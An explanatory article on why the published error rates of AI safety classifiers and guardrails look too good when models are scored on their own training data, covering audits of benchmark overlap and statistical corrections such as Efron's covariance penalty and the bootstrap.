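# Correcting the error rates of safety classifiers scored on their own training data: optimism, the covariance penalty and regularisation

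## Safety classifiers, error rates and why scoring on training data flatters

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail model or content filter, is a learned model that scores a piece of content as harmful or harmless. Companies that run chatbots use one to screen what people type, and often another to screen what the chatbot writes back. Social media platforms use them to screen posts, images and videos. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrails as small, specialised models that a developer can fine-tune cheaply without changing the large language model itself, and compares 19 of them, from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others.

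A safety classifier turns an input, such as a prompt, into a score. The guardrails in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) are built on different language models, but in each one the last layer produces a single number, which a sigmoid function maps to the range from 0 to 1. The operator picks a threshold, for instance 0.5, and the system flags every input that scores at or above it. The operator also chooses what happens after this decision, such as a refusal, a removal or a human review. Some commercial products return only the decision. Kang and colleagues had to leave score-based measures out of their comparison because services such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail do not expose a score.

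Developers fit such a model to examples labelled 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The labels usually come from human annotators, who make mistakes and disagree with one another.

A classifier can make two kinds of error, and a small table of invented counts shows both. Suppose a filter checks 1,000 prompts, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
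| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the filter did not flag, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it did flag, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. A typical false alarm is "How can I not bomb the test at school?", a prompt from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which a filter may flag because of the word "bomb". Published tables often report recall and precision too. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate, or 80% here. Precision is the share of flagged items that were harmful, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 93.5%, only 3.5 percentage points higher than a filter that flagged nothing would score.

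Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones. *Beyond Red-Teaming* sets it in two ways, both using 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from the Toxigen dataset. The first maximises the sum of the share of harmful records caught and the share of harmless records let through. The second puts the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful record, so the miss rate on those records is zero by construction. A new harmful record from the same source still has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring below that threshold, provided the model was not fitted to any of the 100. Fitting a single number to 100 records is therefore enough to make a true miss rate of about 1% appear as 0%.

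### Who publishes the rates

Model developers and academic benchmarks publish most of these error rates, which vary widely. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Google's ShieldGemma 9B had a false-alarm rate of 3.8% and a miss rate of 50.2%, Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B had 4.8% and 34.5%, and WildGuard 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, had 13.1% and 10.9%. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrails, PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and raised false alarms on 9.11% of safe ones. People use such tables to choose a filter for a product, so it matters whether the rates are accurate. The table in *Safety-Flag* marks any guard scored on a benchmark from its own training data, which suggests that such scoring is a problem in practice.

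European Union law requires some of this reporting. Article 15(1)(e) of the Digital Services Act (official text, Council of the EU) requires providers to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the automated means they use for content moderation. Micro and small enterprises are exempt unless they run a very large platform. According to the European Commission, providers have had to report at least once a year since 17 February 2024, and the largest platforms must report twice a year.

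It was unclear from the start what the Act meant by "accuracy". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out that the share of correct decisions is a poor measure when harmful content is rare, and that the Act doesn't specify which dataset to use or whose judgement counts as correct. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) settled part of this. Its instructions call for accuracy, precision and recall for each classifier, plus a description of how the provider calculated them. They list the miss rate and the false-positive rate among further indicators a provider may describe. They do not require providers to score a classifier on items that are new to it, so a platform could use the examples the classifier was fitted to, describe the method in a sentence, and still fill in the template correctly.

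The first transparency reports on the common template were due at the end of February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures of eight platforms for the second half of 2025. Most were close to perfect. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00 but a recall of 0.52, so its automated systems missed 48% of what they should have caught. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.989 and a recall of 0.0015. If YouTube's figures all come from the same set of items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules, and a filter that flagged nothing would have had almost the same accuracy.

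The same mistakes can look large or small depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than one in a thousand of all pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram, and at about one in ten of the pieces removed. Max Davy of the Oxford Internet Institute links recall to users' right to safety and precision to their right to freedom of expression. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* called the accuracy information that platforms had so far published under the Digital Services Act "essentially meaningless", partly because counts of removals and appeals cannot replace human judgement on whether each decision was right. Even when people have judged the decisions, the measured error rate depends on which items they judged, and the worst set to use is the one the classifier was fitted to.

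### A lookup table with no errors

Suppose annotators label 100 different prompts, half of them harmful, and get one label in ten wrong on average, at random. The classifier is a lookup table that returns the stored label for any of these prompts and "harmless" for any other prompt. Scored against the annotators' labels on those 100 prompts, it makes no errors, although about ten of the labels are wrong.

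If the annotators label the same 100 prompts again, the stored label and the new one disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. This happens with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the table's error is 18%. A person who knew the right answer to every prompt would still disagree with the new labels 10% of the time, because one label in ten is wrong. On 100 new prompts from the same source, none of which is on the list, the table returns "harmless" every time and is wrong about half the time.

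These three numbers, 0%, 18% and 50%, are examples of three quantities that are easy to mix up:

- Training error is the average error on the examples used for fitting. Older papers call it apparent error.
- Same-input error is the expected error when the training inputs stay as they are and someone draws their labels again. The literature calls it in-sample or fixed-X error.
- New-input error is the expected error on new inputs with new labels from the same source, also called out-of-sample or random-X error.

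Optimism is the expected error on fresh data minus the expected training error. Its size depends on whether the inputs are fresh or only the labels. For the lookup table, it is 18 percentage points if only the labels are fresh and 50 if the inputs are fresh too.

Ordinary fitting methods have the same fault as a lookup table, in a milder form. Each label pulls the prediction for its own input towards itself, whether or not the label is right. Some of the agreement between predictions and training labels is therefore agreement with noise, which will not recur with new labels.

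Bradley Efron measured the effect in simulations for *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule* (1983). He drew small training sets from two groups and fitted a standard linear rule to tell the groups apart. With 14 cases and five measurements per case, only one of which carried any information, the rule got 7.2% of its own training cases wrong on average. Its true error rate on new cases averaged 25.0%. The best possible rule, built with full knowledge of the two groups, would still have been wrong about 16% of the time, more than twice the training error. With 20 cases, the gap narrowed, with an average training error of 9.9% and a true error rate of 21.9%.

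### Least squares, ridge regression and the first corrections

The theory of how to correct for this began with a simpler problem than guardrails, the fitting of a straight-line formula to data. Describe each of n prompts by a list of p numbers, xᵢ (word counts, for example), and let the score be a weighted sum of them, xᵢ·β, where β is the list of weights, or coefficients. Least squares picks the coefficients that make the squared gaps between labels and scores as small as possible in total:

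minimise Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)²

With many coefficients and few examples, least squares chases the noise. Ridge regression holds it back by adding a cost on large coefficients:

minimise Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ·β)² + λ Σ βⱼ²

λ (lambda) is the penalty strength. When λ is zero, ridge regression is the same as least squares. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero and the predictions fit the training labels less closely. Adding such a penalty is a form of regularisation.

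One more quantity is needed, the noise variance. Write f(x) for the average label that input x would get over many rounds of labelling. The noise variance is the average squared distance of a single label from that average:

σ² = E[(y − f(x))²]

In the lookup example it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the same for every prompt.

Colin Mallows published the classic correction for least squares, Mallows's Cp, in 1973. In one common form, it adds 2σ²p/n to the average squared training error, where σ² is the noise variance, p is the number of coefficients and n is the number of training observations. Each coefficient therefore adds 2σ²/n, whether or not it improves prediction. The noise variance must itself be estimated, and the same optimism can affect that estimate. Efron points out that the average squared residual of a fitted regression understates σ², which is why statisticians usually divide the sum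 of squared residuals by a number smaller than n.

The term "optimism" comes from Efron, whose 1983 paper uses it for the gap between true and apparent error, with true error measured on new cases that have new inputs. Mallows's correction applies when the inputs are fixed. In 1986, Efron derived the bias of the apparent error for a wide family of regression models, with particular attention to yes-or-no outcomes and the share of cases misclassified, which is close to what we need for a safety classifier.

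Efron also found the formula that makes Mallows's correction a special case of something much broader. The University of Michigan's *Degrees of freedom in (statistical) learning*, a set of course notes, states it for squared error and fixed inputs:

optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Here ŷᵢ is the prediction for input i, and the covariance measures how far that prediction moves with its own label when the labels are drawn again. The right-hand side is the covariance penalty. The lookup table gives a quick check. Each of its predictions is the label itself, so each covariance is just the noise variance, 0.09, and twice 0.09 is 0.18. That is the 18 points found above by counting disagreements. (Squared error and error counts coincide when labels and predictions are all 0 or 1.)

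### Six premises

If the covariance penalty worked for safety classifiers, a developer could fit a filter to every available labelled example, add the penalty to its training error, and publish a meaningful error rate. Whether this correction works for a regularised classifier depends on six premises.

1. The covariance identity holds for the fitting method and for the kind of error reported. The Michigan notes give it for any prediction rule, but for squared error, and a miss rate is a count.
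2. Ridge regression keeps the penalty computable. A developer has one set of labels and cannot observe how predictions would move under another, so the covariance has to come from a formula.
3. All labels are equally noisy. This is doubtful on its face, since annotators will agree about a plain request for bomb-making instructions and split over a dark joke.
4. The same inputs can stand in for new ones. For the lookup table they could not, and the difference was 18% against 50%.
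5. Nobody tuned anything on the data used for the report. Both λ and the threshold are settings that developers like to choose by looking at results, and the zero-miss threshold on the Toxigen records is a case of it.
6. The classifier behaves like a linear fit. Ridge regression does, for a fixed λ, because each of its predictions is a weighted sum of the training labels with weights that do not depend on those labels. Most of the guardrails in the benchmarks above are language models with billions of parameters, fine-tuned on labelled examples, and nothing in the algebra of ridge regression guarantees that they will do the same.

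## How often fitting and scoring data overlap, and what it does to a score

Developers tend to score safety classifiers on their own training data by accident, because carefully labelled examples of harmful content are scarce and they use the same public datasets for both fitting and testing. The lookup table held a stored answer for every item in its test, but a real classifier's training data may contain none of the test items, a fifth of them or nearly all. Audits published in 2026 have found examples of each.

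### A test set inside the training set

Baszta is a Polish-language classifier that flags hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its developers fitted it to 26,248 texts. Before reporting results on six public Polish benchmarks, they put every text in lower case, collapsed the spaces and looked for exact matches between each benchmark and the training pool (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, *Baszta*, 2026).

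| Benchmark | Items | Found in the training pool | Kept for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL-Guard | 900 | 899 | none |
| PL-Guard, adversarial split | 900 | 765 | none |
| KLEJ CBD | 1,000 | 149 | 851 |
| BAN-PL | 24,000 | 461 | 23,539 |
| HateCheck-PL | 3,815 | 0 | 3,815 |
| PolyGuardPrompts-PL | 1,725 | 0 | 1,725 |

Both PL-Guard test splits had gone into the training pool as ordinary sources. PL-Guard has manual labels and many safe examples, which made it attractive for both testing and training, and nobody noticed the overlap until Górski and colleagues checked source by source. On PL-Guard, Baszta reached an F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.997 for unsafe content and raised false alarms on 1.0% of safe texts. They attribute these scores to memorisation and excluded both splits completely, including the 135 adversarial items without a match.

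On the four remaining benchmarks, F1 lay between 0.56 and 0.67, and the false-alarm rate between 10.2% and 85.5%. Overlap doesn't explain most of that spread. The 85.5% comes from BAN-PL, where "neutral" posts are those that moderators left up. Many are full of profanity, which Baszta flags. The 1.0% is better compared with the 5.5% false-alarm rate that the same settings gave on safe text in the team's validation data. Even that figure may be a little low, because the team chose the thresholds on the same data.

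### Copies that are not exact

Exact matching finds only identical strings. KLEJ CBD comes from PolEval, a larger corpus that also supplied training data for Baszta, so lightly edited copies could remain among the 851 items the team kept.

Near duplicates arise when someone rewords a prompt, translates it, or fills in one template hundreds of times. Medical imaging has a similar problem. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), an audit of brain-tumour scan datasets, distinguishes copies of one image from different slices of the same patient's scan. A duplicate detector passes two neighbouring slices because they are different files, but they contain almost the same information.

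Generating prompts from templates can also put similar text in both the training and test data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) describes a classifier that detects prompt injection (text that tries to override an application's instructions). Akhi generated 5,441 prompts, most of them by combining 12 task templates with 48 short documents. When Akhi held back a random tenth of the training pool for testing, 70.1% of the held-back prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt, and the classifier got every one right. When Akhi instead tested on new documents, new attack wordings and three types of attack absent from training, accuracy was 75.5%.

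Shared templates probably account for only a small part of that 24.5-point difference. With new documents and new wordings, the classifier still caught every attack of two types in its training data. It caught only 18.2% of attacks hidden by encoding or scrambling, one of the types withheld from training.

Overlap can also exist without any copied text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 public datasets, many of which contain only harmful or only harmless prompts. A second classifier could tell which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a filter could score well by recognising a dataset's style. Fomin measured performance as the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. This probability was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both fitting and testing, and 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets for testing.

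### What text matching finds and misses

Most audits go beyond exact matching and look for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, often 13. They flag a test item if any of its n-grams also occurs in the training data.

Very short sequences of characters match by chance. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers first tried to clean the guardrail's training data by matching four-character sequences, but they had to replace this rule because it removed 92% to 96% of the candidate rows.

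Long runs have the opposite weakness, which is that they miss real overlap. A prompt of 20 words contains eight runs of 13 words, and all eight include the middle six words, so changing any one of those six removes every match. A prompt of 12 words or fewer contains no run of 13, so a 13-gram check would miss even an exact copy. One example is "Suggest methods for obtaining and using firearms illegally", an eight-word prompt from the AdvBench collection of harmful requests.

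Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, compared each of several public safety datasets with the others of its class, first by 13-grams and then by language-model vectors, which are similar for prompts with similar meanings. AdvBench had little 13-gram overlap with the other attack collections, but about 15% of its prompts had a close paraphrase in them. For HarmBench, another widely used collection, the figure was about 10%. Narendra excluded both and kept only datasets with at most 5% overlap on each measure.

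The cleaning methods large AI developers use do no better on reworded material. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for texts that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site CodeForces. They then ran published cleaning methods, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, on these pairs. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. These rates are for programming problems and may differ for harmful prompts.

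Developers know about this limitation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a search for shared runs of eight words and states that a paraphrased or translated benchmark item "will not be found". The highest contamination rate it gives is 0.026%, which is a share of training documents, not of test items. In a million documents, that is 260 documents, enough to hold a small benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training items were reworded benchmark problems, enough to cover all of MBPP.

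The meaning of a clean result therefore depends on how overlap was measured. Tri-Guard is a guardrail that checks the plans of AI agents before they act. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for word sequences shared between its training data and their two test benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm, using seven sequence lengths from one word to 13. They found no overlap at 10 or 13 words. This is good evidence against verbatim copying, but they also take it as a sign of generalisation rather than memorisation. They had used GPT-5.4 to rewrite the tasks in their training set, and a check for long shared sequences cannot detect reworded text. They also checked only task texts and tool descriptions, not the templates that carry the injected attacks in the evaluation.

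These guardrail audits all search the fine-tuning data, but most guardrails start from a language model already trained on a large part of the public web. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own prompt-injection detector, describes it as almost certain that this earlier training data includes the popular public injection datasets, both for its own product and for every competitor. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and training on a web page that contains a prompt is not the same as fitting to the prompt's label. Still, a developer who did not train the base model usually cannot check whether the datasets were included.

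### A fifth of the test prompts

The most detailed audit of a single guardrail covers HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a small model for Russian and English. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*) compared their test items with all 736,803 texts in the training corpus. An item counted as overlapping if it matched a training text exactly or if a training text contained a large enough share of its word sequences. They tested the scan by planting known test items in the corpus. Full copies scored 1, the maximum, and copies with a fifth of the text cut off scored at least 0.7.

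They found overlap in four benchmarks:

- Aegis-2.0, an English set from NVIDIA: 21.3% of 1,964 prompts
- a Russian set of prompt injections: at least 27.1% of 4,417 attacks
- the attack part of S-Eval: 10.0%
- ToxicChat: 3.2%

The team had listed Aegis-2.0 as data to keep out of training, but the step that produced most of the corpus removed only exact matches of whole messages at least 40 characters long. Of the roughly 418 overlapping Aegis prompts, 199 were exact matches, so an audit like the one for Baszta would have missed about half of the overlap.

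Oblakov and colleagues took their Russian injection set from a repository they had also used for training. Their scan found an overlap of 0.07% between an English translation of the same attacks and the training data. They do not treat this as evidence of independence, because the scan compares texts only within one language.

### The arithmetic of partial overlap

Suppose that a share w of the scored items was in the training data and that the rest are new items from the same source. Write E_train for the training error and E_new for the new-input error. If the overlapping items are otherwise typical, the expected reported error is a weighted average:

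reported error = w · E_train + (1 − w) · E_new

Rearranging gives

reported error = E_new − w · (E_new − E_train)

The term in brackets is the optimism for new inputs, so the reported error is too low by w times that optimism. With an overlap of 21.3%, as for Aegis-2.0, and an assumed optimism of 10 percentage points, the reported error is 0.213 × 10 = 2.1 points too low. The lookup table had an optimism of 50 points, so if a fifth of the test prompts were on its stored list, its reported error would be 40% instead of 50%.

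Calling the overlapping items "otherwise typical" assumes that, without the overlap, the classifier would have got them wrong as often as the others. It also assumes that the classifier fits them as closely as it fits its average training example, which is doubtful for a paraphrase.

The formula is for readers of a published table who know what share of the items overlap but cannot rescore the model. Someone who knows which items overlap can drop them and score the rest. A difference of two points can change a ranking. In a comparison of 15 guards by Oblakov and colleagues, the highest F1 on Aegis-2.0 prompts was 0.87, with four other guards at 0.86 and four more at 0.85. The top score came from an NVIDIA guard trained partly on data derived from Aegis-2.0, and that data had some overlap with the test items. Oblakov and colleagues marked the score but could not correct it.

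### What happened when the copies came out

They could rescore their own model, and removing the 199 exact matches from Aegis-2.0 moved its F1 for unsafe prompts from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Their strictest rule, which left 1,570 of the 1,964 prompts, lowered F1 to 0.809. The false-alarm rate stayed close to 16% throughout. F1 is not an average over items, so the formula fits it only roughly, but if the score on the exact copies had been optimistic by 10 points, removing them would have visibly lowered F1.

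The change may be small because the scan also covered messages and metadata that were not training targets. A text match does not prove that the developers fitted the model to that prompt with that label, and a label that was not used in fitting could not have influenced the prediction.

The miss rate changed more on S-Eval. The guard missed 19.4% of the full attack set. All the overlapping items belonged to one family of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules, and the guard missed only 0.4% of that family. Without that family, the miss rate rose to 21.6%. In the formula, the optimism is the difference between 21.6% and 0.4%, or 21.2 points. The family made up about a tenth of the full set, so including it lowered the miss rate by about 2 points.

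That reading holds only if the family is typical, and it probably isn't. Its prompts use public, well-known wrappers, and a guard might have caught nearly all of them even if it had never been trained on them. In that case the optimism is close to zero, and the 21.6% reflects a harder set of attacks. We can't tell from the two miss rates alone which explanation is right.

Removing matched attacks could change recall even less on the Russian injection set, because the guard missed only four of its 4,417 attacks. Even if all four misses were among the attacks without a match, the miss rate there would be about 0.12%. Oblakov and colleagues still warn against treating the 99.9% recall as an independent estimate. They had used some of these attacks to make obfuscated training examples, which the scan cannot detect, so the unmatched attacks may also overlap with the training data.

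The guard caught 88% of the English translations, 12 points below its score on the Russian version, but this difference need not come from overlap. Another small guard, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, also did better on the Russian version, by 16 points, so language and translation can evidently produce a gap of this size without HiveTraceLab's training data.

### When the overlapping items are not typical

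Overlap may affect only one of the two error rates. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, and all of these were harmless, mostly stock instructions and email headers. Such copies can make the false-alarm rate look too low but don't directly affect the miss rate, so the formula needs a separate w for each. If the 10.5% refers to all prompts, 53% of which were harmless, w is about 0.20 for false alarms and zero for misses. Stock phrases are also easy to classify, so the correction would probably be too large even for false alarms. Holding out a whole dataset does not remove these copies, because the duplicate of a held-out prompt is in another dataset.

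Training on some of a test's items can also raise the score on the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic problems. Its accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and by 6.5 points on the other half, or 9 points overall. If the halves were equally hard, removing the copied puzzles from the test would reduce that gain by only 2.5 points.

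Whether the remaining 6.5 points distort the score depends on what the score is for. They are a real improvement on new puzzles of the same kind, so new-input error should include them, but they are weak evidence of improvement on other reasoning tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues found that such gains mostly did not extend to related benchmarks, although the science questions they used as a comparison for the puzzles were a weak control. If safety classifiers behave in the same way, a guard fitted to part of a benchmark could do well on the rest and still be no better on the prompts that users type. None of the audits described here ran this experiment on a guardrail.

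### Why a fall on new prompts does not measure overlap

Without access to the training data, a tester can write new prompts and compare. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that the accuracy of ten guardrail models fell by between 6.5 and 57.2 percentage points from public benchmark prompts to novel ones. Overlap could cause such a fall, but it is only one of two terms:

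fall in accuracy = (error on the new prompts − error on the public prompts without overlap) + w · optimism

The tester observes only the total. The bracketed term can be large even when w is zero, because new prompts may be harder or of a kind the guard's developers didn't anticipate.

The mix of harmful and harmless items also affects accuracy. The filter in the first section's invented table catches 80% of harmful prompts and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. Its accuracy is 86% on a set that is 60% harmful and 81.5% on a set that is 90% harmful, even though the filter and the difficulty of the prompts are the same. Reporting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately removes this effect, but not the effect of harder prompts.

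To isolate the effect of overlap, a tester has to keep everything else fixed, for instance by writing new prompts to the same recipe and in the same proportions as the old ones. Developers can isolate it with less work before they fit anything. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of guardrails, removed duplicates within and between datasets, then split each training dataset into a part for fitting and a part for testing. It kept nine further datasets out of training. A difference between scores on the test parts and on the nine other datasets therefore reflects different inputs rather than duplicates, except for any duplicates the researchers failed to detect. This works only for the classifiers they trained themselves. A tester of another company's guard has to rely on that company's own audit unless the guard's training data are public.

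## The covariance penalty for squared error and for error counts

If a developer has fitted a filter to every labelled example, dropping the overlapping items leaves nothing to score it on. The covariance penalty is meant for this case. It follows from a few lines of algebra, which also show what assumptions it needs.

### The identity for squared error

Keep the n training inputs as they are. Write yᵢ for the training label of input i, ŷᵢ for the fitted model's prediction, and yᵢ′ for a fresh label of the same input, drawn independently of the training labels. For one input, the squared error on the fresh label minus the squared error on the training label is

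(yᵢ′ − ŷᵢ)² − (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = yᵢ′² − yᵢ² + 2ŷᵢyᵢ − 2ŷᵢyᵢ′

Now average over many rounds of labelling and refitting. Both labels have the same distribution, so yᵢ′² and yᵢ² cancel:

expected gap = 2E[ŷᵢyᵢ] − 2E[ŷᵢyᵢ′]

The prediction depends on the training labels only, so it is independent of the fresh label, and the last expectation splits into a product:

E[ŷᵢyᵢ′] = E[ŷᵢ] · E[yᵢ′] = E[ŷᵢ] · E[yᵢ]

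Putting this back gives the definition of a covariance:

expected gap = 2(E[ŷᵢyᵢ] − E[ŷᵢ] · E[yᵢ]) = 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Averaging over the n inputs gives Efron's identity:

same-input error − expected training error = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) calls the covariances on the right "self-influence terms".

The derivation doesn't assume any particular way of turning labels into predictions. The model could be ridge regression, a decision tree or a neural network, and it could include random steps, provided they don't depend on the fresh labels.

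The identity doesn't require equal noise variance either, although many papers assume it when they state the result. Oliveira, Lei and Tibshirani (2021), in *Unbiased Risk Estimation in the Normal Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap Techniques*, give the identity for any fitting method but require every observation to have the same variance σ². They need this because they subtract nσ² from prediction error to get the error in estimating the true averages, and divide the summed covariance by σ² to define effective degrees of freedom. The covariances can differ from item to item. Suppose half the prompts in the lookup table have a noise variance of 0.09 and the other half, on which annotators split evenly, have 0.25. The average covariance is 0.17 and the penalty is twice that, 0.34. Counting disagreements directly gives 18% on the first half and 50% on the second, which also averages 34%.

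The derivation requires the fresh labels to be independent of the training labels. The training labels may depend on one another, as Efron (1986) noted for yes-or-no data in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* Such dependence arises when one annotator labels a whole batch in a lenient mood. But if the same annotator supplies the fresh labels in the same mood, yᵢ′ is no longer independent of ŷᵢ, and the gap becomes 2 Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) − 2 Cov(yᵢ′, ŷᵢ). The penalty then overstates how much the error would rise on this annotator's second round of labels.

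### Counting wrong decisions

A safety filter's published error rates are counts, so the prediction to look at is the decision dᵢ, which is 1 if the filter flags item i and 0 if it doesn't. Squared error and error counts coincide for 0/1 labels and decisions, so the identity applies with dᵢ in place of ŷᵢ, and for each item

expected gap in error count = 2 Cov(yᵢ, dᵢ)

The threshold can take any value, because the algebra involves only the classifier's decisions. Daudin and Mary-Huard (2008), in *Estimation of the conditional risk in classification*, likewise describe the bias of a classifier's training error rate as a covariance between the rule and the labelling of the training data, and use it to build a criterion for choosing between models.

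The total can be split by type of error. An item counts as a miss when its label is 1 and its decision is 0, so the number of misses it contributes is yᵢ(1 − dᵢ). With a fresh label it is yᵢ′(1 − dᵢ). The expected difference is

E[yᵢ′(1 − dᵢ)] − E[yᵢ(1 − dᵢ)] = E[yᵢdᵢ] − E[yᵢ′dᵢ] = Cov(yᵢ, dᵢ)

For a false alarm the expression is (1 − yᵢ)dᵢ, and the expected difference comes out the same:

E[(1 − yᵢ′)dᵢ] − E[(1 − yᵢ)dᵢ] = E[yᵢdᵢ] − E[yᵢ′dᵢ] = Cov(yᵢ, dᵢ)

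On average, misses and false alarms therefore each rise by the summed covariance. Because there are usually far fewer harmful items than harmless ones, the same increase in count raises the miss rate much more than the false-alarm rate.

Here is an invented example. A developer fits a filter to 10,000 items, 200 of them labelled harmful, and the summed covariance is 8.

| | On the training labels | After adding the penalty |
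|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 18 |
| Miss rate | 5% | 9% |
| False alarms | 98 | 106 |
| False-alarm rate | 1.00% | 1.08% |
| Precision | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy | 98.92% | 98.76% |

The miss rate nearly doubles, but accuracy falls by less than 0.2 percentage points, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that scoring on the training data had done no harm.

The correction is exact on average for counts but only approximate for rates. The miss rate divides the misses by the number of items labelled harmful, which would not be exactly 200 in a new round of labelling. Because that number varies, the average miss rate is not exactly the average number of misses divided by the average number of harmful labels. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 labels are uncertain, each with a 20% chance of being harmful, and the rest are certain. The number of harmful labels then has a standard deviation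 of √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 2.8. This is small relative to 200, and the 9% miss rate is off by less than 0.02 percentage points. The variation could matter a lot on a test set with ten harmful items.

F1 and the probability that a harmful prompt outscores a harmless one have a similar problem. Neither is an average of errors on individual items, so the identity gives no exact correction for them.

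### Flipping one label at a time

The covariance describes what would happen over many rounds of labelling, and a developer has one. For independent yes-or-no labels there is a more concrete way to write it. Let pᵢ be the chance that item i gets the label "harmful" (this is f(xᵢ) from before, and has nothing to do with p, the number of coefficients). Hold every other label fixed. The filter then makes one decision on item i if its label is 1, dᵢ(1), and a possibly different one if its label is 0, dᵢ(0). With only two possible labels, the covariance is

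pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · [dᵢ(1) − dᵢ(0)]

Averaging over the other labels gives

Cov(yᵢ, dᵢ) = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · E[dᵢ(1) − dᵢ(0)]

The first factor is the noise variance of the label. The second is the expected change in the item's decision when its label is changed from harmless to harmful and the model is refitted. Efron makes the same comparison in his derivation for logistic regression, as the difference between the probabilities of flagging the item under the two labels.

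An item contributes only if both factors are above zero. A request for bomb-making instructions, which every annotator would label harmful, adds nothing to the penalty even if the model has memorised it, because a second round of labelling would give the same answer. A dark joke adds nothing if the model's decision stays the same whichever label the joke gets. In the example above, suppose the decision on each of the 50 doubtful items always follows that item's label. Each item then contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and together they make up the summed covariance of 8.

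This gives an algorithm:

1. Fit the filter to all n labels and record its decision on each item.
2. Change the label of item i, leave the others alone, and refit, repeating every step that uses the labels. Record the new decision on item i.
3. Subtract the decision made with the label "harmless" from the decision made with the label "harmful". The result is 1, 0 or −1.
4. Multiply it by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
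5. Do this for every item and add up the results. The sum is the estimated rise in misses, and also in false alarms. Twice the sum, divided by n, is the correction to the overall error rate.

If the pᵢ are right and the labels are independent, the estimate is correct on average, because the other n − 1 labels are drawn with the right probabilities.

The calculation requires n refits on top of the original fit. For 10,000 items and a model that takes an hour to train, that is 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months on one machine. Flipping a random tenth of the labels and multiplying the result by ten would cut the time to six weeks, but the estimate would be rough. On average the sample would include only five of the 50 influential items, and if it included three or seven, the estimate would be 4.8 or 11.2 instead of 8. Concentrating on items whose scores lie near the threshold would be more efficient,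 but the model must be smooth enough that flipping one label cannot move a distant score across the threshold, which rules out models that memorise their training data.

Estimating pᵢ is harder, because a single label gives almost no information about how often other annotators would disagree with it. A second, independent label would help, since two labels differ with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). But a developer with a second label for every item doesn't need the penalty, because scoring the decisions against the second labels estimates the same-input error directly, without refitting. The penalty is useful when each item has only one label, and then pᵢ has to come from a model.

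### Efron's bootstrap

Efron's approach, the parametric bootstrap, uses a model of the labels to simulate repeated rounds of labelling. The developer estimates pᵢ for every item, for instance with logistic regression, which models the log-odds of "harmful" as a weighted sum of the item's features. The developer then generates a complete set of artificial labels, in which item i is harmful with the estimated probability, and refits the filter to them. Repeating this B times gives B pairs of label and decision for each item, from which the developer computes the covariance. *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (2022) gives this algorithm for squared error and changes only the last step to handle error counts.

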